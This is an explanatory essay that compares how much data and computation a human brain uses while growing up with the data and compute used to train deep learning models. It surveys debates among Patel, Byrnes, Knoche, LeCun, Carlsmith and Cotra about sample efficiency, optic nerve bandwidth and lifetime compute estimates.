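# Is the brain's learning advantage over deep learning small or shrinking?

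## The claimed human advantage and the case against it

Deep learning is the method behind today's chatbots, image generators and self-driving software. Engineers build a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, and use a training program to tune those numbers on examples instead of writing out the system's skills as rules. The resulting systems can outperform humans, but training them takes an enormous number of examples. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train for years on data from billions of miles.

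Some researchers infer that the brain runs a far better learning algorithm, which people could in principle discover and run on a computer. Skeptics answer that the comparison is unfair, that the difference is shrinking, or that it has little bearing on where AI is heading. The dispute matters for both forecasts and regulation. If a much better algorithm exists, a small group with cheap hardware might one day build AI systems that now require a data center, and governments that monitor only data centers would not detect it.

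### How a neural network learns

The adjustable numbers in a network are called its parameters. A formula that predicts the price of a house as its floor area times one number, plus a second number, has two parameters. The largest language models have trillions. Writers often compare a parameter to a synapse, a junction between two brain cells. A human brain has 100 trillion or more synapses. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many parameters it takes to match one synapse.

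Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, process text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the parameters start at random values. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The program then uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change to each parameter would alter the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over tens of trillions of tokens.

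Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as a math problem, hundreds or thousands of times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) likens this to manufacturing data, because computation is used to find good answers, which the model then learns to predict much as it learned to predict internet text. The method works only if the model already has some chance of success, so AI companies also pay experts in each field for large numbers of worked examples. The feedback is also sparser than in pretraining, where every token supplies a correction. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that training on long chains of reasoning yields less than one bit of information,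 the answer to a single yes-or-no question, for every 10,000 tokens the model writes.

### Two kinds of efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one player masters a card game in 50 rounds and another needs 5,000, the first is a hundred times more sample-efficient at that game. Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. If one method needs 10^23 FLOP to produce a model and another needs 10^24 to produce an equally good one, the first is ten times, or one order of magnitude, more compute-efficient.

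A model can learn from less data without using less computation. Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, notes that four passes over the same text improve a model almost as much as one pass over four times as much new text. The repeated passes use a quarter of the data and the same amount of computation. Both measures are separate from the brain's low power consumption. Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, lists energy, space and speed as separate kinds of efficiency, and a brain could excel at those while learning no better than a network.

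A prior is what a learner assumes or already represents before it meets the data. Someone who opens an unfamiliar video game expects ladders to be for climbing and spikes to hurt, while a network with random parameters has to learn both. Knoche points out that a figure for sample efficiency therefore means little without a statement of what the learner knew at the start.

### The claim in its strongest forms

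Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, makes the boldest claim about computation in *Foom & Doom 1*. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He also expects the training to take a thousand times less compute than LLMs took in 2022. GPT-4, trained mostly that year, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess comes to roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP. His standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

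Byrnes starts with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units. He thinks it begins life in a more or less random state and learns nearly everything it knows. The genome is too small to hold a very complicated design. Yet people used this same design, unmodified, to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had any straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that nobody has found it yet. He calls a future AI that uses such algorithms brain-like AGI.

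Brains show that some physical system can learn this way, but to argue that a gaming GPU could, Byrnes needs an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. In a June 2026 exchange under Knoche's post, he said that this estimate, not sample efficiency, is the main reason he expects low compute requirements. He had already disagreed on this point with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who centered her estimates on the assumption that computers would be about 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, partly because current models need so much data. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes assumes that nobody knows the brain's algorithm yet, and he does not accept the data needs of today's networks as a guide to it.

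Patel claims that people learn from far less data than deep learning models do. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference. The ratio is a million, the top of his range, for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens and 100,000 for one trained on 20 trillion, which is still huge. But a learner could need very little data and a great deal of computation for each piece of it, so Patel could be right about data while Byrnes is wrong about the gaming GPU.

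### Four replies that stand or fall separately

Skeptics often run several objections together. It helps to pull them apart, because evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

The gap may be miscounted, because Patel's 200 million covers only words, and a child also takes in years of sight, sound and touch. Knoche estimates that by age 12 all this input contains about ten times as much information as a leading model's text. Patel and Byrnes both reply that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are still as intelligent as anyone else. The independent writer Gwern Branwen makes the same point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* and adds that raw sensory data is mostly repetition, since someone who sits and looks at a screen learns almost nothing new from one second to the next.

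The gap may also be real but come from unequal starting points. Knoche defends a version of this explanation for most of the post. People start learning to drive with whatever evolution built into them and about two decades of experience, so their thirty hours behind the wheel resemble fine-tuning a model that has already been trained. A pretrained LLM can also learn quickly, often picking up a new notation from one example in its input without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

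Defenders of a large advantage have two good answers to the objection about unequal starts. Patel says that unequal starts cannot explain why models need so much teaching for each new skill. Companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a pretrained model a single skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. Byrnes grants that the usual driving comparison is unfair and proposes a fairer one, in which a general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving. He says no known algorithm would then drive competently, or someone would already have built self-driving cars that way. Knoche concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, and suspects that such a model would be too big for a car's computer in any case. Accounting for unequal starts can therefore shrink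 the most dramatic ratios, but Knoche himself does not think it closes the gap.

A third possibility is that the gap is closing. Even a million-fold gap due entirely to the brain's better algorithm could disappear within a few years if methods improve fast enough. The usual evidence is algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance through better methods or data. But a model can need less compute to train without learning more from each example. Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years and credits most of the gains to more and better data. He argues this indirectly, from the research group Epoch's report that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months. That short lag makes sense if progress comes from data, since competitors can copy data from a public model's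 answers far more easily than they can copy training tricks.

The last reply is that the gap hardly matters for the pace of AI. As Patel himself observes, a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so very wasteful training can still be profitable. Knoche thinks that even a permanent hundredfold disadvantage in data would not prevent rapid automation of jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* applies similar reasoning to AI research, where better AI might speed up the development of still better AI, and predicts that data problems will slow that loop without stopping it. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt expects the first year after AI takes over AI research to bring progress worth about six orders of magnitude of effective compute (training compute multiplied by the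 gain from better methods). Even a thousandfold advantage for the brain might look modest next to that.

### Who holds what

Few of these writers are entirely on one side. Knoche accepts that better sample efficiency is available and names some of the missing parts, such as learned models of the world that a system can practice inside. But he thinks most of them reduce the data needed by using more computation, and he doubts that training an AGI will take less than a thousand times the computation the best consumer GPU can manage. If he is right, Patel's gap could close without bringing Byrnes's low-compute AGI any nearer.

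Branwen finds most of the standard explanations unsatisfactory, but thinks networks learn about as well as people from small amounts of data in like-for-like tests. He sees no sign of a secret brain architecture, since the proposed biologically plausible learning rules do no better than backpropagation. He blames how people size and train networks. His proposal, which he calls speculative, is to train enormous networks on small, varied datasets, with large parameter changes at each step. If it works, it would save both data and computation. He therefore doubts Byrnes's explanation but partly agrees with him about how much there is to gain.

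Cannell agrees with Byrnes that most of the brain is a general-purpose learning system, but they disagree about what kind. Cannell thinks deep learning already rests on the same principles and that the brain is close to the limit of what such a system can get out of its data and computation. If so, there is no major algorithm left to discover, and a human lifetime's worth of computation is a reasonable target for AI. Cannell sees this as a reason to expect AGI fairly soon.

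Greenblatt disagrees with Byrnes mostly about the order of events. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicted that weaker and less efficient versions of any new method would come first, perhaps in combination with LLMs. He expects that someone with a much bigger cluster would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Byrnes replied that a half-finished version of the brain's algorithm would do nothing that LLMs cannot already do, so hardly anyone would notice it until it was almost complete.

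### Two forecasts from the same gap

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that people learn far more efficiently than current AI, that larger LLMs will not fix this, and that something fundamental is missing. Bouchard concludes that AGI is far away, arguing that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little data and that nobody knows how to give a machine that ability. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. Byrnes, however, thinks a small group could discover what is missing with little warning. He guesses that the new kind of AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years and then go from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence within about two years.

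When Knoche first called these conclusions nearly opposite, Byrnes objected that they sounded compatible, and Knoche reworded the sentence to say that the two differ over risk and timelines. Byrnes has a point about the dates. His range runs from 2030 to 2050, counted from 2025, and an arrival in 2040 would fit both views. They differ over whether an early arrival deserves serious weight and how much warning the world would get. Both questions depend on how hard the missing algorithm is to find, which cannot be learned by measuring the gap.

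Patel shows that a large gap is compatible with a third forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 at the latest, because he thinks AI that matches the best AI researchers will come first and speed up the rest. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeated that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at real jobs.

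## How much data a child receives

Patel estimated that a model receives about a million times as much data as a child, while Knoche estimated that a child receives about ten times as much as a model. These estimates are compatible because Patel counted words and Knoche counted signals from the senses. Each comes from a short calculation, and changing one input can change the result greatly.

### Words heard and read

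Patel's 200 million words cover roughly 16 waking hours a day over 18 years. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had 50,000 times as much text, and one trained on 100 trillion has had 500,000 times as much. Patel counts each word as one token. At three quarters of a word per token, the person's total rises to about 270 million tokens, and both ratios fall by a quarter.

Two thousand words an hour is high for speech alone. In 329 families in the Denver area, children between two months and four years old wore a small recorder, and software estimated how many words adults spoke nearby. The average was about 12,700 words in a 12-hour day, or just over 1,000 an hour. It stayed roughly level after the first few months. Eighteen years at that rate comes to 83 million words. *Growing Up in a Digital World*, a study of 84 two-year-olds, used the same kind of recorder and found a higher average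 of 17,267 words a day, or 113 million over eighteen years. Both totals exclude television, other children's speech and reading, so the true total by adulthood is higher. Patel's 200 million looks reasonable for someone who reads a good deal, but is perhaps twice the true figure for someone who does not.

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated rough limits rather than an average. At the upper end, a child hears a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and more than 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week would add about 10 million words a year, raising the upper limit to about 400 million. At the lower end, where adults talk much less around children, a child hears about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age 5 and roughly 30 million by age 20 without any reading. The recordings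 of the 84 two-year-olds fit these limits well. Adults spoke about 4,200 words a day in the quietest home and about 34,400 in the most talkative, which would come to 31 million and 251 million over 20 years. This agreement suggests that Frank's range is about right, although one day of recording is a poor guide to a whole childhood.

Frank compared his limits for human language input with the training data of GPT-3 (500 billion tokens) and Chinchilla (a trillion, by his figure) and found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. Some open models now train on as many as 40 trillion tokens, which is between 100,000 and more than a million times as much language as the same people have received by age 20. The gap has grown since 2023 because developers bought and collected more text, not because networks became worse at learning. The size of a training set shows how much text a company chose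 to use, which may be far more than the model needed to reach a given skill.

Among children, too, the amount of language they hear explains little of the difference in their abilities. In the Denver recordings, the number of adult words around a child accounted for at most 8 percent of the variation in scores on language and cognitive tests, after adjusting for age. The words themselves may not cause even that much, since talkative parents also tend to have more education. Frank points out that a child who hears far less language than others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

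### What the eye sends to the brain

A word count leaves out nearly everything a baby experiences. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made the best-known attempt to count the rest in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibers. If each carries 10 bytes a second, the brain receives 20 megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, so the total is about 1,150 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). LeCun compared this with 10 trillion tokens of text, which take up 20 terabytes at two bytes each. The child has received 57 times as much data as the text contains, though a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish the text.

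With one byte per fiber instead of ten, the child's total drops to 115 terabytes, still almost six times that body of text. But the comparison now includes more text. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in July 2026 LeCun put all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input at about 100 terabytes each. A little over two years earlier, his argument had the child receiving more than fifty times as much data as the text contained. He still concludes that people learn most of what they know by watching and handling the world, so that conclusion cannot depend much on the exact ratio.

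Measurements of how much data an optic nerve fiber carries favor the lower figure. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig ganglion cells, whose fibers form the optic nerve, while showing the retina short films of natural scenes 60 to 100 times each. A cell's firing varies over the course of a film and also somewhat between showings. The researchers treated the variation between showings as noise and subtracted it from the total, which left the information about the scene. Each cell sent an average of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on its type. A guinea pig has about 100,000 of these cells in each eye, which together would send about 875,000 bits a second. A human eye has about ten times as many, so the researchers estimated that it sends data at roughly the rate of an Ethernet connection, then commonly 10 million bits a second.

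Knoche used this result in June 2026 to correct LeCun's calculation. He replaced 10 bytes per fiber with 10 bits and counted the second eye as adding only 20 percent, because both eyes see mostly the same scene. That gives 12 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12, the total is 300 terabytes, compared with about 4,000 under LeCun's original assumptions.

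Knoche also adjusted the estimate for text. A reader can often guess the next letter, so an English character carries only about one bit of information, and a token of four characters carries about four. A training set of 40 trillion tokens therefore contains about 20 terabytes of information, and the child has received 15 times as much. The same text takes up 80 terabytes on a disk, and by that measure the child has received only four times as much. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might double the child's total.

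This calculation is better than LeCun's, but it treats text and vision unequally. Knoche's figure for text counts only the information that a good predictor cannot guess from context. Nobody has made the same correction for the visual stream. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, though they acknowledged that neighboring cells carry some of the same information. Knoche notes that visual experience also repeats itself over longer periods. Removing this repetition would bring the ratio below 15.

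The rate per cell is uncertain too. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists measurements ranging from about 2 bits a second in rabbit cells responding to flashing spots to 21 bits a second in one group of guinea pig cells. With everything else in Knoche's calculation unchanged, those rates would give 60 and 630 terabytes. The low figure probably matters less, because a flashing spot contains very little information for a cell to transmit.

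### From a billion bits a second to ten

The estimate depends even more on where the data is counted than on the rate per fiber. Most of the data that reaches the eye never reaches the brain, and very little of what reaches the brain shows up in behavior.

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that one cone, a light receptor used in daylight, can transmit about 270 bits a second. An eye has 6 million cones, which together can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. They put the capacity of the optic nerve at no more than 100 million bits a second, assuming that each fiber fires 50 times a second under strong stimulation. That is ten times Koch and colleagues' figure, mostly because the guinea pig cells fired only 3 to 10 times a second while the films played.

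Zheng and Meister calculated how much information people use when they act, and found rates of around 10 bits a second across many tasks. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, which at one bit per character is 10 bits a second. Players in one competition study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a player who memorizes one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

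The table multiplies different data rates by the same 200 million waking seconds and compares each total with Knoche's 20 terabytes of text. It includes two figures from *The restless brain*, a neuroscience article that gives much lower estimates of how much data leaves the retina and how much reaches the visual cortex.

| Where the counting happens | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with the text |
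|---|---|---|---|
| Light receptors, rounded down from Zheng and Meister | 1 billion | 25,000 terabytes | 1,250 times as much |
| Optic nerves, at LeCun's 10 bytes per fiber | 160 million | 4,000 terabytes | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves, at 1 byte per fiber | 16 million | 400 terabytes | 20 times as much |
| Optic nerves, with Knoche's correction | 12 million | 300 terabytes | 15 times as much |
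| Output of the retina in *The restless brain* | 1 million | 25 terabytes | about the same |
| Input to the visual cortex in *The restless brain* | 10,000 | 250 gigabytes | one eightieth |
| Behavior, from Zheng and Meister | 10 | 250 megabytes | one eighty-thousandth |

The totals differ by a factor of 100 million. The bottom row is close to Patel's result, since 200 million words at five bits each come to 125 megabytes. Someone can therefore make the child's total larger or smaller than the model's by choosing to count near the eye or near the hand.

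The top row is the easiest to reject, because data that never leaves the eye cannot teach the brain anything. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, an informal online estimate, counted data at the receptors and reached 158,000 terabytes over 30 years. Commenters replied that the optic nerves carry only 1 to 10 million bits a second, at least a hundred times less than this estimate implies. The figure of 10,000 bits a second for the visual cortex looks too low. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits a second, so just a thousand neurons could carry that much.

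The rate in the bottom row has a different problem because it measures choices, and a system can learn from far more data than its choices contain. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate is how much uncertainty about the result of a task a person can remove each second. Pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. Similarly, an image classifier that picks one of 1,024 labels for each photograph produces 10 bits per photograph, but it learned to pick labels from millions of pixels.

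Zheng and Meister treat 10 bits a second as a limit on intake. They calculate that a person who lived for a century without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes through the senses. The memory contests give them some support, because a contestant has to take in the cards before recalling them. But memorizing a random deck is an unusual task, and it may be a poor guide to how a child learns what a dog looks like. Zheng and Meister concede that no experiment could directly detect information stored faster than behavior can reveal it. The corrected optic nerve figure is about a million times the behavioral one, and neither measurement can narrow that range.

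### How much of the stream is worth learning

We could know exactly how much data reaches a child's brain and still not know how much the child can learn from it. The data includes the repetition that Branwen points out, as well as a lot of detail that is new but useless. For example, the exact texture of a carpet takes many bits to describe but teaches a child almost nothing about carpets.

In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that no system can predict every detail of a video and that a good learner finds a simpler description that leaves out whatever it cannot predict. A person who drops a bottle knows that it will fall and perhaps splash, without predicting each droplet. LeCun made the argument about data volume famous, but he also designs systems to discard most of the data. He could reply that the part worth keeping is still large,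 and he did say in July 2026 that video is redundant but full of evidence about how the world works. When Lex Fridman asked him in 2024 whether language might already be a compressed form of such knowledge, he answered that intelligence needs some grounding in reality. He did not estimate how much of the child's data was useful.

Zheng and Meister tried to estimate how much the brain learns from simple visual regularities. In a well-known experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganized to match. The kittens saw edges within about 40 degrees of the full 360. Although they had months of visual input, learning that restriction perfectly takes only log2(360/40), or about 3 bits. Similar statistics of natural scenes, such as the usual mix of colors, also come to a few bits each. They are much the same across the visual field, so the brain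 does not have to learn them separately for every point. For these simplest regularities, the volume of visual data greatly overstates how much is learned, but knowing what faces, tools and liquids do must take far more than 3 bits.

The total depends heavily on this judgment. Patel includes the senses and estimates tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still well short of a model's text. At four bits per token, Knoche's 300 terabytes would be 600 trillion. Patel does not show his arithmetic, but 100 billion tokens over 18 years of waking life would be about 260 a second. Branwen thinks an image usually holds as much information as a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, so that rate allows for about one new image a second at most. Whether this is too few depends on how much a child learns from small changes from moment to moment.

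A total based on every waking second also includes many seconds when a person is paying little attention to his senses. Byrnes observes that someone playing chess in his head or going over an embarrassing memory is mostly not attending to them.

### What blind and deafblind people show

The strength of the argument from blind and deaf people depends on how much of the data they miss. Byrnes believes that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the data going to the brain, and that vision and hearing together supply more than 99.5 percent, though he says he did not double-check these figures and that the method of calculation is controversial. If Knoche's figure of 300 terabytes of vision is combined with these percentages, a blind child would receive about 3 terabytes by age 12 and a deafblind child about half of that. Both totals are well below the 20 terabytes of information in the model's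 text, yet Byrnes considers even deafblind people about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on a missing sense. Branwen is more cautious, writing that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

The evidence from blindness is stronger than the evidence from deafblindness. Helen Keller, the most famous deafblind person, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, so she began with some visual and auditory data. Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but signing is also language, and a deaf child in a signing family may see a great deal of it.

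One reply is that a blind child still has touch and the other senses, and Byrnes's percentages may understate them. In the informal estimate that counted data at the receptors, vision supplied about 96 percent and touch about 3 percent. If vision is limited to the 10 million bits a second that the optic nerves can carry, it supplies less than the 40 million estimated for touch. The touch figure would also fall if someone counted it at the nerves, but one commenter looked for a good estimate and found none. Knoche guessed that the other senses would double the total, which implies that they carry as much data as vision, so a blind child would still receive 15 times as much as the model. The argument from blindness therefore counts against the volume claim only if touch carries little data, which is likely but which nobody in this debate has measured.

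Another reply is to drop the claim about volume and keep the idea of grounding, that words get their meaning from experience of the things they name. Frank lists touch, taste and smell alongside sight as experiences that could ground words, and he separately mentions conversations in which the child takes part. Knoche thinks that children learn most of what a word means before they hear it, so that "zebra" attaches to a category they have already formed. None of this requires sight. LeCun describes babies of about eight months who discover gravity by repeatedly throwing toys from a highchair, and a blind baby can do the same experiment by hand and ear. Blind people's normal intelligence is therefore good evidence against the claim that the quantity of visual data makes people efficient learners, but weak evidence against the claim that experience of the physical world does.

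Branwen reports that adding images has been useful but has not made models improve much faster with scale, although one might expect a sharp improvement if grounding gave such a large advantage. Language models also learn a lot about the visual world from text alone. Training on robot data has not helped with other tasks, while models trained on text have helped robots a good deal. He takes this as evidence that the missing senses do not explain the gap.

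One weakness of this evidence is that those models had already read far more than any child. A network that has read thousands of descriptions of falling cups has less to gain from watching one fall. The same images might help much more if the network had read only 100 million words, and experiments with child-sized training sets can test this. LeCun also objected in 2024 that the vision extensions of language models were "basically hacks" and that their developers did not train them on video. On his view, small gains from a poor method are weak evidence of how much a better one could learn from visual data.

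Byrnes points out that leading models now train on images and video too, so a comparison is lopsided if it includes sight for the child but only text for the model. He does not know how much images and video would add to the model's total, though he guesses a lot. A twelve-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, or 55,000 hours. Patel mentions that developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations for robots, and one million hours is about 18 times as long as the child has been awake. At the rate Knoche uses for the eyes, a million hours of video would come to about 5,400 terabytes, so a model trained on that much video would have received far more visual data than the child.

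## A lifetime of brain computation against a frontier training run

Patel's million-fold gap is in data. Byrnes's claim about a gaming GPU depends instead on comparing the computation a brain does while a person grows up with the computation a company uses to train a leading model. The usual figure for the brain is 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers get it by estimating how fast a computer would have to run to do what a brain does, then multiplying that speed by the time a person takes to grow up. Nobody has measured the figure, because neurons do not perform floating-point operations.

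### How fast a computer would have to run

Most of this debate relies on one estimate of that speed. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to estimate what speed would be enough to perform any mental task that a person can. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find a number that would be enough for a new one, though a better design might need far fewer.

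Carlsmith puts the most weight on counting the signals between brain cells. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels along its branching fiber to its synapses, where it can affect whether other neurons fire. A brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Synapses therefore receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. The simplest model uses one FLOP per spike at each synapse, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case synapses are more complicated, so his range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

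This budget also has to cover learning, mainly the gradual changes in synapses. Carlsmith thinks it probably does, partly because these changes are slow compared with spikes, but he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. This uncertainty weakens any comparison of two learners that uses his figure.

Another method scales up from a program that can already do the job of one part of the brain. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP per second at ten pictures a second, the rate at which people can recognize them. Carlsmith guesses that recognizing pictures takes up 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, and that a program as good as a person would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. He calls these guesses "very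 made-up", and other choices give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

Estimates scaled up from the retina to the whole brain span an even wider range. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and his figure scales up to between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second. Figures based on neural networks that predict how individual retinal cells fire scale up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP per second. Those networks may do far more arithmetic than the retina's function requires, so Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

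Energy sets a looser limit. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so even a perfect computer of the ordinary kind could perform only about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second on the brain's 20 watts. This limit isn't strict, because the brain might avoid erasing so many bits, but Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed it.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10 percent.

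### From a second to a lifetime

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) multiplied this speed of 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 10^24 FLOP. A billion seconds is about 32 years, roughly how long a person takes to reach peak productivity. She called the result the lifetime anchor and used it as one of six possible guides to the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

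Counting 18 years of waking life, about 380 million seconds, instead of 32 years would lower the total by less than a factor of three. Uncertainty about the brain's speed has a larger effect. Carlsmith's main range gives a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, so the usual figure could be a hundred times too high or too low without any exotic assumption about the brain. At 10^21 FLOP per second, the total would be 10^30 FLOP.

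Cotra then applied her thousandfold penalty for computers. She based it partly on the data needs of current models. She also argued that human products typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts, and that babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a network would have to learn. Finally, she thought that if 2019 budgets had been enough for transformative AI, some rich company would already have built it. According to Epoch AI, her final median for this anchor was about 10^28 FLOP, and she gave the anchor only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast.

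Byrnes answers both points in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. If no one has discovered the brain's algorithm yet, companies' failure to build such an AI is weak evidence of what it would cost. He also thinks the manufacturing comparison counts the same penalty twice. Carlsmith had already translated neurons into computer arithmetic, and a computer doing that arithmetic would use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain. Byrnes is right about the double counting, but it does not affect Cotra's argument from data. Current networks need more data because of how they learn, whatever chips they run on, and a developer without the brain's algorithm still has to pay for the extra training.

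### Training runs since 2019

Training a standard language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a third of the central estimate for a human lifetime. Google's PaLM passed the central estimate in 2022, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, the largest run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate.

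Epoch gives no estimate for GPT-6, but *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), from the Chinese gaming site 3DM, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. If 100,000 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, the total would be about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Six months at 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed, would give about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

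Two other figures support an estimate of this size. An Epoch researcher interviewed for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* thought a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. The standard chip at the time was less than half as fast as a Blackwell. Epoch also finds that compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another year of that growth after Grok 4 would bring the largest runs to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

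The table compares each run with the low, central and high estimates of a human lifetime of brain computation. It also includes AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II. For GPT-6 it uses the rounded figure 10^27.

| Model and year of release | Training compute in FLOP | If a lifetime is 10^22 | If a lifetime is 10^24 | If a lifetime is 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
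| AlphaStar, 2019 | 10^23 | 10 times | one tenth | one thousandth |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 30 times | three tenths | three thousandths |
| PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 250 times | 2.5 times | one fortieth |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2,000 times | 20 times | one fifth |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 times | 500 times | 5 times |
| GPT-6, 2026 | about 10^27 | 100,000 times | 1,000 times | 10 times |

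On the central estimate of the brain's computation over a human lifetime, training runs passed that amount between 2020 and 2022, and the largest now use 1,000 to 3,000 times as much. On the high estimate, they passed it only in 2025. If a lifetime takes 10^30 FLOP, no company has used even 1/300 of that in a training run.

### Forethought's five orders of magnitude

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is the best-known attempt to turn such a comparison into an efficiency gap. It assumes 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime and a step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, so the same increase would put GPT-6 at about 10^29 FLOP. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would be about five orders of magnitude less efficient than the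 brain. Forethought presents this as a rough estimate and grants that GPT-6's operations might be more or less useful than the brain's.

The GPT-6 that OpenAI released used far less compute than forecast, since even 3 × 10^27 FLOP is more than 30 times below the forecast. No company could have completed a run of 10^29 FLOP in 2026. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the capacity of the largest site to more than double by the end of 2026, to over 40 GPT-4-scale runs a month. A run of 10^29 FLOP equals 5,000 of these and would take about ten years at that rate. With GPT-6's estimated compute, Forethought's method gives a gap of about three orders of magnitude.

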